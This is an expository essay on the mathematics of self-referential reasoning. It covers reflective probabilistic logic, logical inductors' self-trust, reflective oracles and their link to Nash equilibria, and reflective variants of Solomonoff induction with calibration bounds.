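Consider a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 0.5. If P(G) were 0.4, the rule would make P assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. P would then assign probability 1 to G, which contradicts P(G) = 0.4. If P(G) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is above 0.5, and therefore probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) must be 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but probability 0.5 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.5.

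The rule has to be limited to open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. If it also covered the closed interval from 0.5 to 1, P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is at least 0.5, and therefore probability 0 to G.

An older response to the liar paradox treats such sentences as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors objected that the language then has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many interesting sentences that aren't paradoxical also become undefined. Their scheme gives every sentence a probability. They argued that little is lost when some probabilities lie between 0 and 1, since most meaningful claims are uncertain anyway.

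#### From the 2013 function to a market

One clear advantage of the 2013 function over a logical inductor is that its rule holds exactly for every sentence, including a single G. The inductor's theorems constrain its prices only in the long run, so they don't constrain today's price for any particular λₙ.

However, no program can compute P, because P gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic while remaining coherent. The existence proof, which uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, gives no method for finding P. A logical inductor is less exact, but an algorithm can compute it. It also allows self-trust, in the sense of a relation between what a reasoner believes now and what it will believe after more thought. The 2013 scheme does not include this relation, which requires beliefs from at least two dates.

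*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also proves a limit on the 2013 function, P. It distinguishes the rule as a fact about P, seen from outside, from a general statement of the rule inside the language. If P is coherent and obeys the rule from outside, it must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and also satisfies the inner version. The plan had been to condition P repeatedly on its own reliability, which is impossible if that reliability has probability zero. One commenter suggests allowing a small error in the inner rule. The reply is that this works for one sentence at a time, but that Christiano may have had a proof that it fails for all sentences at once when the error is small enough.

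A logical inductor's trust in its axioms is limited in a similar way. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function g, the price of "no contradiction has a proof of g(n) symbols or fewer" tends to $1 as n grows. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, converges to something strictly between $0 and $1.

### Which later selves deserve trust

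In 1995 van Fraassen set out to answer examples that critics had raised against Reflection. Most resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement and had himself tied to the mast. Suppose he foresees that during the song he will be 95% confident that it is safe to swim to them. Reflection would require him to be 95% confident already, which is absurd. The weaker General Reflection Principle does not by itself avoid this problem, because if Ulysses is sure what he will think, the range of his possible later opinions contains only 95%.

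One reply is to restrict the principle to changes of opinion that improve one's beliefs. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original rule as a rule about learning or favourable changes in general. The restriction is sensible, but Ulysses can apply the restricted rule only if he already knows which changes are favourable.

The definitions in Self-Trust impose a similar restriction. The later price Pₘ(φₙ) is whatever the same algorithm outputs on day m, after more computation and more theorems. If someone alters the machine that runs the algorithm, its outputs may no longer be Pₘ(φₙ), in which case the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem also does not apply to a different program that replaces the algorithm.

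The theorem only excludes misplaced trust that continues forever, so it may not rule out brief tampering, even if the tampering is written into the sequence of prices. A logical inductor can have arbitrary prices on finitely many days. Its prices on day 1,000 could be nonsense, and its prices on day 500 need not reflect this.

The later day must also be one that a program can identify. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) points out that an inductor is not guaranteed to trust the prices it would reach after unlimited time, because those limits need not be computable. It asks whether some logical inductor for Peano arithmetic does trust them. One obstacle is that the axioms should be able to prove that the limits exist, so Garrabrant adds an instruction to set every price to zero forever if a contradiction turns up. The instruction never takes effect if arithmetic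 is consistent, but it lets the axioms prove that the prices converge either way. A commenter suggested instead changing how the deductive process behaves after a contradiction, but was unsure whether this worked.

An inductor can trust its later prices and still be a poor guide to action. The 2017 paper notes that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm and may not have good beliefs about counterpossibilities, meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Suppose a program uses the inductor's prices to choose between a box with $5 and a box with $10, and the inductor is practically certain that the program will take the $5. The inductor might also believe that the other box would be empty if the program took it. The program would then take the $5, and the inductor would never see a result that disproved its belief. Self-Trust doesn't rule this out,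 because the inductor assigns almost no probability to the program taking the $10.

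## A program that asks an oracle what it will output and outputs the opposite

A logical inductor's prices for below-p sentences approach p only over a long sequence of sentences. A reflective oracle gives an exact answer to a similar question about a single program, because the program can behave randomly. The test case is a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself is likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

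### Why other predictors fail

The obvious way to predict a program's output is to run it, but if two programs try to predict each other this way, neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think.

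No cleverer method works for every program either. Suppose a program called Predict always halted with an output of 0 or 1, and was correct for every program that outputs 0 or 1, including programs that use Predict. We could then write a program D that runs Predict on D's own code and outputs the opposite. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. Whatever Predict outputs for D is wrong, so Predict cannot exist.

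A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program ever stops. It can also predict an ordinary program's output if we ask it about a modified version that stops only if the original outputs 1. But if D can consult the halting oracle, D is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle cannot answer questions about it. A stronger oracle could predict D, but not programs that consult the stronger oracle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the result as a hierarchy in which no type of machine can answer questions about its own type. Kusum notes a similar problem with predictors of sequences. For any deterministic oracle, computing the best predictor's forecasts requires a stronger oracle. The stronger oracle allows a larger class of hypotheses, and it cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for that class.

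### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the hierarchy with a single oracle that answers questions about the programs that consult it, and sometimes answers at random. The programs can toss coins and call the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that stops with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle O answers 1, meaning "above", or 0, meaning "below". It is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

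- if M outputs 1 with a chance greater than p, the oracle always answers "above";
- if M outputs 1 with a chance less than p, the oracle always answers "below".

M runs with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers about M's chance of outputting 1 can affect that chance. If the chance is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds.

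The odds for a given query never change, but each answer is independent of all the others, even if a program repeats the query. A list of the odds for every query therefore describes the oracle completely.

### Solving the opposite-output program

Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a program M that returns 1 − O(M, 0.5). M queries the oracle O on whether M's chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below".

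Let a be the chance that the oracle answers "above", so that M outputs 1 with chance 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer "above". Then a would be 1 and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a were less than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer "below", and M would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So a must be 0.5. This is consistent because M then outputs 1 with chance exactly 0.5, and at that threshold the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin.

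Now change the threshold to 0.8, so that M returns 1 − O(M, 0.8). The table shows what happens for different values of a.

| Oracle answers "above" | M outputs 1 | Answer the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| never | always | always "above" |
| 10% of the time | 90% of the time | always "above" |
| 20% of the time | 80% of the time | either |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | always "below" |
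| always | never | always "below" |

Only the middle row is consistent. If a is less than 20%, M's chance of outputting 1 is above 0.8, and the oracle should always answer "above". If a is more than 20%, that chance is below 0.8, and the oracle should never answer "above". So every reflective oracle must answer "above" exactly 20% of the time, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

The oracle's forecast for M is 0.8, not the 20%, because 0.8 is the threshold at which its answers change. If we ask about the same program, the oracle always answers "above" at 0.79 and "below" at 0.81, and its answer is random only at 0.8.

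Even if M asks the question more than once, some value of a makes its chance of outputting 1 exactly 0.8. Suppose M asks twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are "below". The answers are independent, so its chance of outputting 1 is (1 − a)², which equals 0.8 when the oracle answers "above" about 10.6% of the time. If M instead asks 1,000 times and outputs 1 if most of the answers are "below", the right value of a is about 49%. M can estimate a by asking repeatedly, but such a value still exists because M's chance of outputting 1 varies continuously with a.

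### Why a reflective oracle exists

The right odds for one program are easy to find, but the oracle needs odds that work for infinitely many programs at once, and these programs can query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such odds exist.

The construction starts with any two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One gives the oracle's chance of answering "above" for each query, and the other gives a claimed chance of outputting 1 for each program. A set-valued map sends these lists to all the revised lists that meet certain rules.

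For a query (M, p), the revised chance of "above" must be 1 if M's claimed chance is greater than p, and 0 if it is less than p. If the claimed chance equals p, the revised chance can be any number from 0 to 1.

The rule for a program looks one step ahead in its computation:

- If the program has stopped, its revised chance is its output, 0 or 1.
- If it takes an ordinary step, its revised chance is the claimed chance of the program that remains after that step.
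- If it tosses a coin, its revised chance is the average of the claimed chances after heads and after tails, weighted by the coin's odds.
- If it calls the oracle, its revised chance is the average of the claimed chances after each answer, weighted by the oracle's current odds.

Looking only one step ahead makes the revised chances continuous, even for programs that run for a very long time. Only the oracle's odds jump, when a claimed chance crosses a threshold, and at the threshold the map includes every value from 0 to 1. This makes the sets convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires, and also closes the graph. For example, if the threshold is 0.8, the odds of "above" stay at 1 as claimed chances approach 0.8 from above, and at 0 as they approach from below. The map includes both of these limits at 0.8.

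For the opposite-output program with threshold 0.8, the map involves only the oracle's chance a of answering "above" and the program's claimed chance e. It sends e to 1 − a. It sends a to 1 if e is above 0.8, to 0 if e is below 0.8, and to any value from 0 to 1 if e equals 0.8. The only fixed point is a = 0.2 and e = 0.8. If the map allowed only a single answer at 0.8, such as "below", there would be no fixed point.

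At a fixed point of the full map, each program's claimed chance fits what the program does at every step. Fallenstein and colleagues show by induction on the number of steps that this makes the claimed chance equal to the real chance for programs that stop. So the oracle with the odds in the first list is reflective.

The proof doesn't show how to calculate the probabilities. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes it as non-constructive and gives another proof that produces a limit computable oracle. There can also be more than one reflective oracle, since some programs have several consistent answers.

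### Finding a probability by repeated halving

The oracle only answers "above" or "below", but a program can use these answers to estimate, to any precision, another program's chance of outputting 1. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, asks about the midpoint, keeps the half that the answer indicates, and repeats. For a program whose chance is 0.8, the first four steps are as follows.

| Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval |
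|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | above | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | below | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | below | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries leave a width of less than 0.001, and twenty leave about a millionth.

If a midpoint equals the chance exactly, the answer can be random. For example, if the chance is 0.75, the second query could get either answer, leaving an interval of either 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.75 to 1. All later answers move the other endpoint closer to 0.75, so the search still converges. Wyeth and colleagues observe that a program can never determine the chance exactly in this way, and that this is how the oracle avoids the usual contradiction.

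A small change to the search lets one program imitate another without running it. SamEisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, adds a fair coin toss after each query. On tails, the program stops and outputs the oracle's latest answer (1 for "above", 0 for "below"). On heads, it continues with the half of the interval indicated by the answer. If the original program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the imitation outputs 1 with probability 1/2 at the first query, 1/4 at the second, 0 at the third and fourth, 1/32 at the fifth, and so on, which adds up to 0.8. The imitation needs two queries on average, however long the original would take to run.

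It follows that a single program with access to the oracle can imitate every program that has such access. A diagonal argument would normally rule this out. Number the programs, let c(i, n) be program i's chance of outputting 1 on input n, and consider a new program that outputs 1 on input n with chance 1 − c(n, n). This program must also have a number, say k, so c(k, k) = 1 − c(k, k). This equation would have no solution if every chance had to be 0 or 1, but 1/2 satisfies it. SamEisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles, but points out that the derivation is circular because the oracles' existence depends on Kakutani's more general theorem.

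Reflective oracles answer questions about what programs output, but they can't generally be used to tell whether a program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method of doing so works with every reflective oracle. If one did, a program could use it with a limit computable oracle to calculate the oracle's probability of answering "above" about the program itself at threshold 0.5, instead of just asking for an answer. The program could then output 0 if that probability is more than half and 1 otherwise. Because this program never behaves randomly, the oracle would have to give the correct answer about it with certainty, but the program's output would always make that answer wrong. A program therefore can't have a reliable way to calculate the oracle's probabilities, although it can ask the oracle about itself as often as it likes.

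### Two players who predict each other

In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if both players choose the same side of a coin, and the second wins otherwise. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it does not take part in the game. Classical game theory lets players randomise, but a description of the game has to list them as special objects. With a reflective oracle, the players can be ordinary programs in a world that is itself a program.

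Each player uses a helper program E. First scale the player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The helper simulates what the player would get from heads and from tails, given the other player's move, and outputs 1 with chance

(payoff from heads − payoff from tails + 1) ÷ 2.

This chance, averaged over the other player's possible moves, is more than 1/2 exactly when heads has the higher expected payoff. The player asks the oracle about E at threshold 1/2, then plays heads if the answer is "above" and tails if it is "below". Simulating the other player doesn't cause an infinite regress, because that player's program makes one call to the oracle and stops.

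Suppose the second player in Matching Pennies plays heads more than half the time. The oracle's answers must then make the first player always play heads, and so must make the second player always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the second player plays heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. The second player must therefore play heads with probability exactly one half, and similar reasoning gives the same probability for the first player.

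The players' random choices come from the oracle's answers, so those answers must be independent. If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same query, the second player could repeat the first player's query, learn the first player's move and win every time.

#### A version with unequal stakes

Now suppose the first player wins $3 from the second if both play heads, $1 if both play tails, and nothing otherwise. Let x and y be the first and second players' chances of playing heads. On average, the first player wins 3y dollars by playing heads and 1 − y dollars by playing tails, and these are equal when y = 1/4. The second player loses an average of 3x dollars by playing heads and 1 − x dollars by playing tails, and these are equal when x = 1/4.

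No other chances are consistent. If y were above 1/4, the first player would always play heads, so the second would always play tails and y would be 0. If y were below 1/4, the first player would always play tails, so the second would always play heads and y would be 1. The argument for x is similar. Both players therefore play heads one quarter of the time, and the first wins 75 cents per round on average.

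Both helper programs output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle can answer at random. It answers "above" 25% of the time for these programs, compared with 50% for the opposite-output program at the same threshold. In the game, the odds of each player's answer must make heads and tails equally good for the other player. If the first player favoured heads, which can win $3, the second player would avoid heads.

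#### The link to Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better on average by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use the oracle in this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, which means the two conditions hold for each player's helper program at threshold 1/2. This result applies to any number of players with two actions each. Players with more actions can compare them one after another, keeping the best so far.

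The theorem holds because the conditions on a reflective oracle match those for a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, a player may choose an action with positive probability only if no other action has a higher expected utility. Likewise, the oracle must recommend the better action whenever one is better, and may randomise only when they are equally good. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to play it.

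Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with self-ratification, a condition that the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it still looks best once you take into account that you will choose it. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, tossing a coin is self-ratifying for the first player, but playing heads isn't, because choosing heads is evidence that the opponent will play tails.

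Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's odds for a finite set of queries. The queries must be about programs that ask only about each other and make a limited number of calls. The game for the opposite-output program with threshold 0.8 has three players. The main player can take a payoff of 0.8 or bet on the program outputting 1, and its chance of betting becomes the oracle's chance of answering "above". A second player answers the program's calls to the oracle, and a third plays a variant of Matching Pennies with the second, which forces the second player's odds to match the main player's. The main player is willing to randomise only if the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly 0.8.

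### Exact agreement with chance

For each individual program that stops with probability 1, the threshold at which the oracle's answers change is exactly the program's chance of outputting 1. Repeated runs of the opposite-output program with threshold 0.8 therefore behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the share of 1s approaches 80% at a known rate. The calibration guarantee for logical inductors doesn't specify how quickly observed frequencies approach the assigned probabilities.

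Because the forecast is exactly 0.8, a sharp test that counts every forecast of 0.8 or more detects no miscalibration in these runs. But if the tester sorts the runs by the oracle's answer, every run with the answer "above" outputs 0 and every run with the answer "below" outputs 1. The forecast of 0.8 is therefore correct only for someone who doesn't yet know the answer, much as a randomised forecaster's guarantee holds only if the opponent can't see the draw.

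The agreement is less exact for programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with chance 0.3, outputs 0 with chance 0.5 and runs forever with chance 0.2. The extended version of the definition lets the oracle's answers change at any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this as a drawback, because the oracle arbitrarily divides the 0.2 chance of running forever between the two outputs, and proposes a different oracle for sequence prediction that avoids the problem.

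The truth of a below-p sentence, by contrast, is fixed. Rerunning a logical inductor's algorithm for day 1,000 produces the same price, so that day's below-80-cents sentence is either true every time or false every time. The 80 cents reflects only what traders can't work out in limited time, and a reflective oracle has no such uncertainty. An ordinary program can compute that day's price and output 1 if it is below 80 cents and 0 otherwise, and the oracle's forecast for this program is 1 or 0, whichever is correct. *Embedded Agency* counts this as a major limitation of agents based on reflective oracles, because they are assumed to know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

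### Is the randomness just assumed?

The definition avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random in the one case where a definite answer would cause it. jessicata says in *Forum Digest* (2015) that this randomisation prevents paradoxes. One could object that this assumes the solution. Nothing in the opposite-output program explains why a device would answer "above" exactly 20% of the time, and the oracle has the right odds only because we required it to be reflective.

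One reply is that allowing the oracle to randomise does not ensure that suitable odds exist. The conditions apply to every program at once, including programs that ask about each other in long chains, and the existence theorem is needed to show that they are consistent. Some similar definitions are inconsistent. For example, if the oracle always had to answer "below" when the chance equalled the threshold, the opposite-output program would have no solution. Also, game theory already assumes that players can randomise with whatever odds an equilibrium requires, and the oracle moves this assumption from the players to a device they share.

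This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether the oracle is a good model of forecasting. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A forecast of "80% likely to go north" can be exactly right if the builders choose the route by asking the oracle whether that chance is above or below 80%, because the oracle's random answer then makes the route random. If the builders can read the number 80% and follow a fixed rule, the route is certain and the forecast is wrong. Reflective oracles exclude this case by giving programs only answers of "above" or "below". Exact agreement depends on this restriction as well as on the choice of forecast.

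## A bit source that reads the predictor's forecast and works against it

A reflective oracle can forecast a program's output only if you give it the program's code. A forecaster usually sees only the output so far and has to work out what kind of source is producing it. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s, is the standard idealised way to do this for a sequence of bits. It learns to forecast any source that a computer can simulate, but no computer can simulate a source that reads Solomonoff induction's forecasts and does the opposite. The reflective predictor, a universal sequence predictor built with a reflective oracle, can treat its own forecasts as part of the world it is learning about.

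### Solomonoff induction

Each hypothesis is a program that produces bits, possibly using coin tosses. A program of k bits gets a starting weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so short programs begin with most of the weight. After each new bit, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that bit, then rescales the weights. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts.

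Suppose there were only two hypotheses with equal starting weights, a fair coin and a program that always outputs 1. After three 1s, the coin's weight has been multiplied by 1/8 and the program's is unchanged, so the weights rescaled to sum to 1 are 1/9 and 8/9. The forecast for another 1 is 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1, or about 94%.

Write M(x) for the probability that this mixture gives to a string x. If a hypothesis ν has starting weight w, then

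M(x) ≥ w × ν(x) for every string x,

because w × ν(x) is one of the terms that add up to M(x). This property is called dominance, and it means that no hypothesis can outperform the mixture by more than a fixed factor, however long the sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state a standard consequence. If a program of k bits computes the whole sequence, the probabilities that M gives to wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit program that is about 69, over an infinite sequence.

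#### Why the mixture is not one of its own hypotheses

Some programs get stuck and never produce another bit. Kusum points out that no program can list the hypotheses that always give proper probabilities, so Solomonoff induction has to include the ones that get stuck as well. Their weight goes to neither 0 nor 1, so the probabilities that M gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The remainder is in effect the probability that the sequence ends.

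A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so its approximations can move up as well as down. The forecasts are only limit computable, which means no ordinary program can calculate them.

The contrary source always outputs the bit to which M gives less probability, and no hypothesis in the class produces the resulting sequence. Like Dawid's forecaster, M gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the source were a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, dominance would require M to give those bits a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for every n, but M gives the first 101 bits at most 2⁻¹⁰¹. The same contradiction arises for any other starting weight.

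### A copying rule that the ordinary predictor does not learn

A source can cause trouble without being contrary about every bit. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered sequences with a simple rule: every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They proved that for some choice of the odd bits, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

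The odd bits come from a process that works against M's approximations. For a chosen number n, the process starts with the empty string. It runs the approximation of M until it gives more than 2⁻ⁿ to the string followed by some bit b, then adds the other bit to the string and repeats. Each step abandons a branch with probability more than 2⁻ⁿ, and the total probability is at most 1, so the string stops growing within 2ⁿ steps. M then gives at most 2⁻ⁿ to the string followed by either bit.

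The string is much more probable than that, because a short program can produce it from n alone. Its probability is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 30, ignoring the constant, the string has a probability of about 1/900, while its two continuations have a combined probability of less than 1 in 500 million. M therefore assigns less than two millionths to the two possible next bits combined, and almost all the probability to the sequence ending there.

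Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence on which this happens repeatedly, then write every bit twice. M keeps assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending just before an even-numbered bit.

M fails to learn the copying rule only because of the leak. Dividing its probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, so that they add up to 1, gives a predictor that learns this rule and any other computable rule that fixes some of the bits. Lattimore and colleagues were surprised that this normalisation mattered, since it makes no difference to the other results that they knew of.

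Their proof for the normalised version relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of that result, and they supplied their own bound. On the bits that the rule fixes, the squared errors have a finite sum, so the errors tend to zero. The bound is weak because it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. They also found a computable rule for which the sum of the unsquared errors is unbounded, although it may grow only slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of bits.

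### A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

Fallenstein and colleagues ended their paper on games by suggesting that a reflective oracle would let a predictor model an environment that contains the predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) worked this out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Their hypotheses are programs that read the bits so far, may consult the oracle, and output the next bit. They replace any program that might get stuck with an imitation that finds the program's probabilities by repeated halving. The imitation always stops and gives each bit at least as much probability as the original did, so no probability is lost.

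The predictor is also a program of this kind. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the starting weights and computes the probability that this hypothesis would have produced the bits so far. It keeps the hypothesis with that probability and otherwise starts again. Once it keeps a hypothesis, it runs that hypothesis to get the next bit. In the example with the coin and the program that always outputs 1, after three 1s the predictor keeps the coin one time in eight when it picks it, and the other program every time. The coin is therefore one in nine of the hypotheses it keeps, so it outputs 1 with a probability of about 94%, which exactly matches the Bayesian forecast.

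The predictor's hypotheses include every program with access to the oracle, so they include the predictor itself and any source that consults the oracle about the predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor proved that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true chances for every source that a program with oracle access can simulate. One of their examples is a source that outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The stable chance of a 1 from this source is one half.

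#### Filling in the missing probability

This method of picking and keeping hypotheses requires starting weights that a program can calculate to any chosen precision. Weights based on the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis don't qualify, because a program can only approximate them from below. Leike and colleagues stated that the mixture belongs to its own class even with these weights. Wyeth and colleagues gave a more careful construction, because a forecast requires dividing by the probability of the bits so far, and a lower bound on that probability doesn't give a lower bound on the forecast.

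Their solution is a program Q that asks the oracle about itself. Let ξ be the completed version of Q, in which the oracle has assigned any missing probability to 0 or 1. After a string x, Q outputs the bit b with chance

(the sum of w × ν(xb) over all hypotheses ν) ÷ ξ(x),

where w is the starting weight of ν. The denominator depends only on forecasts for bits that have already appeared, so Q can find it to any precision by halving. Multiplying both sides by ξ(x) shows that ξ(xb) is at least the weighted sum, which is dominance again.

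If the starting weights add up to 1, ξ is an exact Bayesian mixture. The usual weights add up to less. If they add up to 0.9, the hypotheses account for 0.9 of the probability of the first bit, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.1 between 0 and 1 in a way consistent with its other answers. The predictor's probabilities can then slightly exceed the weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities, but the theorems below require only dominance.

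#### Approximating the oracle

The algorithm that Leike and colleagues use to produce a limit computable oracle lists all possible queries and works in stages. At stage k, a candidate oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability of being answered "above", which must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The algorithm runs the programs in those queries for k steps, allowing for rounding, and rejects the candidate if the results already violate the conditions for a reflective oracle. Otherwise, it tries to extend the candidate to stage k + 1, and goes back to try another candidate if no extension exists.

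Suppose the opposite-output program with threshold 0.5 is among the first three queries and finishes within three steps. At stage 3, the possible chances of "above" are multiples of 1/8, and the allowance for rounding is 1/16. If the chance of "above" is 5/8, the program outputs 0 with probability at least 9/16, which is more than half. The oracle would then always have to answer "below", which contradicts the 5/8 chance of "above", so the algorithm rejects this candidate. It rejects all nine possible values except 4/8.

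Each stage has a finite number of candidates, so the algorithm can revise its choice at each stage only finitely often, and its choices converge to a reflective oracle. With this oracle, the reflective predictor's forecasts are limit computable. Ordinary Solomonoff induction's forecasts are also limit computable, so the reflective version is no harder to compute in this sense.

#### An oracle that answers only about the mixture

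*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the reflective oracle with an oracle that answers only one kind of question: whether the mixture's probability for a bit b after a string x is greater than a threshold p. The hypotheses in the mixture can query the same oracle, so the mixture, which the paper calls a reflective universal inductor, predicts sources that read its forecasts. Proving that such an oracle exists again requires a fixed-point argument. A program that gets stuck now adds nothing to the probability of either bit.

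This has two drawbacks. Everyone who uses the oracle has to share one set of starting weights, whereas a reflective oracle can serve predictors with different ones. For each output bit, a program must also set a limit on its queries before making any. Agents built this way can plan any chosen number of steps ahead but can't plan optimally over an infinite future. The paper acknowledges that a reflective oracle's arbitrary division of missing probability hardly matters for prediction if the true source always produces another bit, since the usual convergence theorem and error bound still hold.

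### Comparing the predictor with altered versions of itself

Kusum uses the fact that any hypothesis a program can compute from ξ's forecasts is itself in the class that ξ dominates. One can therefore take the predictor, change some of its forecasts by a computable rule, and treat the altered version as a hypothesis. If the rule takes K bits to describe, then for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−(K+C) × (the altered version's probability for x),

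where C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language but not on the rule or the sequence.

If K + C is 100, the altered version can never be ahead by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰, so its total advantage in log probability never exceeds 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. If it gave each bit that occurred 10% more probability than ξ did, it would reach that limit after about 727 bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such bound, because no ordinary program can compute M's forecasts to alter them.

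#### Rules that give only a range

Consider a rule that puts the chance of a 1 between 70% and 90% whenever the last two bits were both 1, and is silent otherwise. Many different sources obey it, including some that no program can simulate. Kusum's interval theorem covers any rule of this kind, with computable lower and upper limits after each string. For every source that obeys the rule, the distance from ξ's forecast to the permitted range tends to zero with probability 1. If dₜ is the distance on day t, the expected value of

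d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

is at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2. With K + C = 100 this is about 34.7, so the forecast is expected to be more than 10 percentage points outside the range on no more than 3,466 days in all.

For the proof, alter the predictor by moving any forecast outside the range to the nearest end. Suppose that the forecast is 50%, so the altered version gives 70%, and the true chance is 80%. The altered version's average advantage on that day is

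0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.167.

It is at least 2dₜ² (here 0.08) wherever the true chance lies in the range. The total advantage is limited, so the distances dₜ must shrink. Kusum extends the theorem to events over the next several bits, such as "at least two of the next five bits will be 1".

The copying rule is a special case. After an odd number of bits, the permitted range contains only the value of the last bit, and after an even number it runs from 0 to 1. The reflective predictor therefore learns the rule on every sequence that obeys it, even if someone chooses the odd bits based on its forecasts. It also learns probabilistic rules, such as "each even bit copies the one before it 90% of the time". Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised ordinary predictor learns such rules.

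For rules without chance, the comparison bound gives a stronger result than the interval theorem. An altered version of the predictor ξ gives the copied bit a probability of 1 and otherwise keeps ξ's forecasts. Each time ξ gives the copied bit a probability below one half, the altered version's advantage grows by at least ln 2, so with K + C = 100 this happens at most 100 times. The probabilities that ξ gives to wrong bits at even positions add up to no more than 69.3. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that for the normalised ordinary predictor, this sum grows without limit under some rules.

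### Calibration on every sequence

The interval theorem assumes that the source obeys some rule. Kusum's calibration theorems assume nothing about it. Let pₜ be the forecast for bit t, let w be a test that gives each forecast a weight from 0 to 1, and let Wₙ be the total weight over the first n days. The weight must be something a program can compute from better and better approximations to the forecast, which rules out jumps. If Wₙ grows without limit, then

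[w(p₁)(bit 1 − p₁) + … + w(pₙ)(bit n − pₙ)] ÷ Wₙ → 0

on every sequence of bits, without exception.

The proof turns the test into a bettor. The bettor starts with $1 and each day buys y × w(p) shares, at p dollars each, for every dollar it has, where y is a fixed fraction of at most one half. Suppose the forecast is 40%, the weight is 1 and y is one half. For each dollar it has, the bettor pays 20 cents for half a share, and ends the day with $1.30 if the bit is 1 and 80 cents if it is 0.

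This bettor corresponds to an altered version of the predictor, which multiplies ξ's probability for each bit by the bettor's return on that bit. In the example it gives

- 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 to a 1,
- 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to a 0.

These always add up to 1 because the bet is fair at the predictor's odds. The bettor's money always equals the probability the altered version assigns to the bits so far, divided by the probability ξ assigns to them. By the comparison bound, it can never exceed 2^(K+C) dollars.

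A lasting bias would break this limit. Using the inequality ln(1 + v) ≥ v − v², Kusum shows that the weighted average error is at most

(K + C) ln 2 ÷ (y × Wₙ) + y.

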